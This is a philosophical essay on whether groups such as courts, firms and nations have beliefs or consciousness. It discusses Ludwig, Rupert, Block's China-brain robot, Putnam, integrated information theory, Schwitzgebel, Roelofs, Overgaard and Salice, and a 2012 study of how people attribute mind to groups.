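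The discursive dilemma looks like a counterexample, as Johannes Himmelreich has argued, because a court can find someone guilty when none of its judges does. Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, replies that these findings don't conflict, because "find" has two meanings here. Each judge finds the defendant not guilty in the sense that she thinks the evidence is too weak. The court finds him guilty in the sense that it issues an official finding, which no judge could do alone. Each judge also intends that they convict him together if the votes on the premises come out a certain way, so there is no need to posit anyone besides the judges who intends the conviction.

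Ludwig's reply seems right about courts, but it is less clear that it works for a large organisation that outlasts its members. An insurance company might refuse to cover houses less than five metres above a certain river, a line that an actuary worked out from flood records in 1990. The actuary has since died, and the clerks who apply the line look up the height in a table and have never thought about the river. Someone who knows only that the company believes low houses flood can predict that it will turn down her neighbour, and that it would cover him if he raised his house on stilts. She doesn't need to know any of the clerks, and her prediction will still hold when all of them have retired.

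An individualist can explain the refusals by saying that each clerk believes the table requires him to refuse, and wants to keep his job. If refusing is all the company does about the river, its "belief" also fails Bennett's condition, because one simple mechanism explains the same behaviour. But suppose the company also sets money aside before wet winters, presses the council to build a flood wall, and moves the line once the wall is up. Separate departments do these things, and the staff of each know little about the others. Saying that the company believes low houses flood, and wants to avoid paying for the damage, shows how these actions are connected, which a list of clerks and their instructions would not.

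In a later book, *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit made a related argument that outsiders have little chance of predicting or persuading a group if they think only about its members. Rupert finds this puzzling, since the book also describes procedures that show exactly whom to persuade. If a separate panel of specialists votes on each premise, for example, an outsider should talk to the panel that looks easiest to persuade. He points out that the lobbying industry works this way. But lobbyists spend years learning how an institution works, which a homeowner choosing an insurer hasn't done.

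Convenience for people who know little about a group's members is still a weak reason to believe in group minds. Defenders can appeal to Dennett's Martians, who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and still miss that he wanted to buy shares. In the same way, they can argue, someone who knew every clerk could miss what the company believes. Rupert has a good answer. The Martians know about physics and miss something of another kind, whereas a theorist who knows what the judges think already includes beliefs in his theory. The only question is how many beliefs to include, and he should include no more than he needs.

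Counting beliefs may not be the right way to settle it, though. If the judges' attitudes and the procedure together fix what the court believes, then someone who accepts them assumes nothing further by mentioning the court's belief, just as someone who knows five people's heights assumes nothing further by mentioning their average. For the same reason, the court's belief can't be an extra cause that pushes the verdict one way when the judges push it the other. A group's belief is worth mentioning when it lets us see something we would otherwise miss. The court's belief doesn't, because the judges' own thoughts are about the contract and explain the verdict in more detail than "the court believed he was liable". But hardly anyone at the insurance company has any thoughts about the river, so mentioning the company's belief about it does show us something new.

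### Are they beliefs of the same kind?

Rupert also discusses Christian List's argument from the social sciences for provisionally accepting that firms have beliefs and desires. His reasons are that economists' best theories of how firms behave attribute these states to them, and that we should generally accept the existence of the things our best theories mention. Rupert replies that different kinds of things can share a name, as the two minerals called jade do. Groups don't date or raise children, so it wouldn't be surprising if the states that govern a human life were quite different from those that govern a firm.

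Rupert proposes that if psychologists could turn their best models of human thought into good models of firms by small adjustments, that would be evidence that both think. He draws the test from physics, where adding terms for friction and an outside push to the equation for an ideal pendulum gives a family of equations that describes many different systems. This is good evidence that these systems are all oscillators. Rupert doubts that psychologists' models can be extended to firms in this way. A theory of prices may match a small part of human psychology, such as how someone manages a household budget, but nothing in it corresponds to most of the rest of human psychology.

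The test is fair, and it is harder to pass than Figdor's because a single shared equation wouldn't be enough. But how hard it is depends on how much detail we require. If a believer's memory must have all the quirks of human memory, then octopuses and intelligent aliens may fail too.

Rupert's more telling observation is that groups are less flexible than their members. The Supreme Court issues decisions and a basketball team plays basketball, but neither does much else as a group, while each of their members can also cook, tell jokes and study for an exam. A single person, by contrast, can do far more than any specialised part of her brain. We therefore need her beliefs to explain how she switches from one task to another, but we seldom need a court's beliefs to explain anything like that.

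This difference helps with a problem that the redundancy objection creates for people. Walter's head contained a committee of five tiny people. Their beliefs and their voting rule explain why he crossed the road to the bakery, so by Rupert's reasoning Walter's own belief that it sold bread would be redundant. Sober's point that such a committee can't explain what believing is doesn't answer the objection, which is only about why Walter took this one walk. Walter's committee is as flexible as he is, and perhaps we should accept that his belief is redundant, or say that he believes things only in the way a court does.

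With a split-brain patient, the objection usually runs the other way, because we already accept that the patient has beliefs and the hemispheres' beliefs are the proposed addition. It would be odd if the right answer depended on which set we accepted first, so it is better to ask, again, what each set explains. What P.S.'s right hemisphere had seen explains why he pointed to the shovel. His beliefs as a whole person explain how he gets through a day at school, and nobody has shown that two separate sets of beliefs would explain this any better. We can also interview the members of a court individually, away from the court. The parts of a person never leave the person, and the veto committees that theorists infer from a diner's choices can't be interviewed at all.

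### A robot full of little men

Some wholes made of people would be as flexible as a person. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1978) describes one in order to criticise functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever state plays the right part in connecting what goes into a creature, its other mental states and what it does. On a simple version of the theory, a table of rules can describe a mind completely. Block illustrates such tables with a machine that sells Coke for a dime, which is worth two nickels. The machine has two states and follows four rules:

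| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inserts a nickel | give nothing, go to state 2 | give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Someone inserts a dime | give a Coke, stay in state 1 | give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

Four people inside the machine could do this job if each knew one rule and could see a card showing the current state. Block imagines a robot that works the same way but follows a table that describes you. From outside, it looks like you. Inside its hollow head, lights show what is reaching its senses, buttons control its muscles, and a card on the wall shows its state. One little man's whole job is to wait until the card shows G and light 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. If a billion men are needed, the people of China could do the work for an hour. They would use radios to communicate with one another and with the body, and satellites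 would display the card.

Suppose the robot butters a slice of toast. The men's beliefs and the rules explain every button they press, but no man in the robot has a belief about toast. To explain why the robot reached for the butter, and why it would have looked in the cupboard if the dish had been empty, we have to say that the robot itself wanted toast and had beliefs about where the butter was. This is like the stockbroker and the Martians, and unlike the court, because the whole has beliefs about something the parts never think about. Rupert's point about flexibility doesn't count against the robot, since the robot can do everything you can and each man's job is tiny.

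Even Ludwig accepts that, if functionalism is true, the robot and the people who run it make up an individual agent. The people don't jointly do what that agent does, any more than your molecules jointly do what you do. His reduction of group action therefore allows for a mind whose parts are people. It implies only that panels of judges and teams of piano movers aren't such minds.

Block himself thinks there is good reason to credit such a system with beliefs, provided it matches human psychology in detail and not just in outward behaviour. Any psychological theory true of you would then be true of it. He doubts that it would feel anything. He also argues that two people may function alike but have different experiences. Suppose one of two identical twins has worn lenses since birth that swap red with green. By the age of 21, both call grass green and stop at red lights. They may function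 in just the same way, but grass may not look the same to both of them. It is much harder to imagine two people who function alike when one believes the bank is open and the shop shut, and the other believes the reverse.

Block argues that we know creatures with brains have experiences because we are such creatures. This is his answer to the objection that a lump of grey tissue is no more likely to have feelings than a crowd of little men. He adds that the screams of a robot controlled by such a crowd are weak evidence of pain, because somebody designed it to scream whenever you would. His point about design doesn't apply to a group that nobody designed to imitate a person.

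### Could one mind contain others?

Some philosophers have tried to rule out minds like the robot's in advance. In 1967 Hilary Putnam, who was then defending functionalism, stipulated that nothing that feels pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation needed to feel pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing in pain.

Block points out that the stipulation excludes either too little or too much. If it excludes only things whose parts all have minds, it doesn't exclude the robot, whose arms and legs have none. If it excludes anything with even one part that has a mind, it implies that pregnant women can't feel pain. Block also argues against excluding only things in which the parts with minds do essential work. He imagines a region of space where tiny people fly ships that behave exactly like electrons, protons and other particles. You settle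 there, eat food made of these ships, and within a few years your body consists mostly of them. It is hard to believe that you would gradually stop feeling pain as the ships replaced your particles, since your neurons would still fire as they always did.

Integrated information theory is stricter. Its exclusion postulate says that only the highest-scoring of several overlapping systems is conscious, so a conscious whole can't have conscious parts. Suppose two people in conversation score 40 each and the pair scores 3 (the numbers are invented). Then each person is conscious and the pair isn't. If engineers linked their brains until the pair scored 41 and each person still scored 40, the pair would become conscious and the two people would stop being conscious, even if they went on chatting as before. This rule is better motivated than Putnam's because it is part of a general theory and wasn't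 added just to exclude bees. But it will persuade only those who accept the theory, and it concerns consciousness, not belief.

Schwitzgebel thinks such principles are unmotivated. Having rejected them, he argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists hold that creatures are conscious because of how their matter is organised. Few of them would deny consciousness to an intelligent alien just because its brain was spread over detached limbs, or was made of millions of insects instead of neurons. The United States has hundreds of millions of people who constantly exchange information. It defends its borders, imports what it needs, keeps track of its own population and replies to messages from other countries. Schwitzgebel couldn't find any feature materialists usually consider important for consciousness that rabbits have but the United States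 lacks.

He didn't claim that the United States is conscious, and one can take his argument as a reason to doubt materialism, or to doubt that we know which kinds of organisation matter. A materialist could also object that the comparison is too loose, because nearly everything on the list describes what the country does only in broad terms. The list doesn't show whether the country's parts are connected in the way that a rabbit's neurons are. As with Aleph and its robots, much depends on how directly information passes between the parts.

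The philosopher François Kammerer offered materialists a different solution. Roughly, he proposed that a whole isn't conscious if it has the organisation of a conscious being only because its parts represent that organisation and act accordingly. An American soldier goes to war because he knows that his country is at war, and a diplomat delivers a reply because she knows that it is her country's. The pilots of Block's tiny ships, by contrast, think only about electrons, so Kammerer's principle doesn't imply that you would stop feeling pain.

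This principle fits most people's intuitions better than Putnam's stipulation does, but it isn't obvious why it should be true. Suppose two crews run identical robots. One crew knows that it is running a copy of a mind, and the other believes that it is playing an enormous card game. Both crews see the same lights and press the same buttons. If the principle implies that only one robot is in pain, then whether a robot is in pain depends on what its crew believes it is doing.

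### When belief and experience come apart

William James gave an older reason to doubt that the minds of several people could add up to another. In 1890 he asked his readers to imagine twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence, and argued that however hard they concentrate, nobody will be thinking of the whole sentence. In *Combining Minds* (2019), Luke Roelofs disagrees with the general lesson that philosophers have drawn from such cases, arguing that a whole can share in the experiences of its parts, and that how unified these experiences are depends on how the parts are related. James's twelve men have almost none of the relevant connections, while the two halves of a brain, where we already know that experience is unified, have many.

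If Roelofs is right, experiences can combine, but this wouldn't help to explain what courts do. Suppose Judge 2 has a headache. One could say that the court has a headache too, in the sense that part of it has one, just as a car touches the kerb when its tyre does. But the headache explains nothing about the verdict unless it affects how Judge 2 votes, and then we need only mention her headache, not the court's. Conversely, the company that bought the guard against electrocution acts on the conclusion that it should give up the pay rise, though none of its owners has ever had the experience of judging that conclusion to be true. So the company's conclusion can't be a combination of such experiences.

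Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, argue that groups don't have beliefs because they aren't conscious. Pettit, List and the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen think that groups can believe things without being conscious. Overgaard and Salice reply that believing something means taking it to be true, which requires a disposition to judge consciously that it is true. You can believe that Oslo is in Norway while asleep, but only because you would judge that it is if the question came up when you were awake. A group without consciousness can't make such a judgement.

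A defender of group belief might say that a company takes something to be true when it states it, relies on it and corrects people who deny it. On this view, the information is available for reasoning, speech and action. Block in later work called this access consciousness, as opposed to the consciousness involved in feeling something. Overgaard and Salice doubt that anything could have access consciousness while entirely lacking the other kind, and they argue that belief requires the other kind anyway.

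Their argument may be right about the ordinary word "belief", and it largely fits Schwitzgebel's view that a thing with no experiences is at best a borderline believer. But it does little to weaken explanations of what groups do. If we say only that the insurance company believes* that low houses flood, using Schwitzgebel's term for belief without the commitment to consciousness, we can still predict the refusals, the savings and the campaign for a flood wall. These predictions would fail only if feeling something changed how the company reasons or acts. Similarly, we can predict whether Block's robot will look for butter in the cupboard without knowing whether it feels pain, even though its pain would matter enormously to how we should treat it.

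### One mind or many?

The idea of a mind made of minds may also seem absurd partly because of how people judge groups, which two American psychologists studied in four experiments published in 2012. In the first, 24 people rated 20 groups, including the McDonald's corporation, the New York Yankees and all Facebook users. They rated from 1 to 7 how much each group had a mind of its own, and how much its average member did. The researchers described having a mind as being able to plan, intend and think for itself. The more mind people saw in a group, the less they tended to see in its members, with a correlation of −0.60. With 18 other people and 20 other groups, the correlation was −0.71.

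The psychologists then varied how close-knit a group seemed. They had 62 people read about student clubs. Some read, for example, that everybody in the drama club came from Ypsilanti, Michigan, and lived in the same house, while others read that its members came from all over the world and lived all over the city. In the last experiment, 25 people watched one cartoon of fish of the same size swimming together and another of fish of different sizes swimming in different directions. The table shows the average ratings.

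| | Mind of the group | Mind of the average member |
|---|---|---|
| Close-knit clubs | 4.48 | 5.43 |
| Loose clubs | 3.15 | 6.05 |
| Fish swimming together | 4.72 | 2.52 |
| Fish swimming separately | 3.36 | 5.16 |

People also held close-knit groups more responsible for what they did as a group. The psychologists suggest that people may be able to attribute only a limited amount of mind, or may stop looking for a second mind once they have found one that explains what happened. If so, a philosopher's feeling that a court can't have a mind because its judges already do might come from the same habit, which would make it poor evidence for a principle like Putnam's.

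But the psychologists also mention a simpler explanation. When fish turn together, each one shows less sign of deciding for itself, and the shoal seems more like it has a single plan. Someone could therefore rate each fish lower and the shoal higher without believing that a mind can't contain other minds. The members of the close-knit clubs even scored higher than the clubs did, so people who credited a club with some mind of its own still credited its members with minds.
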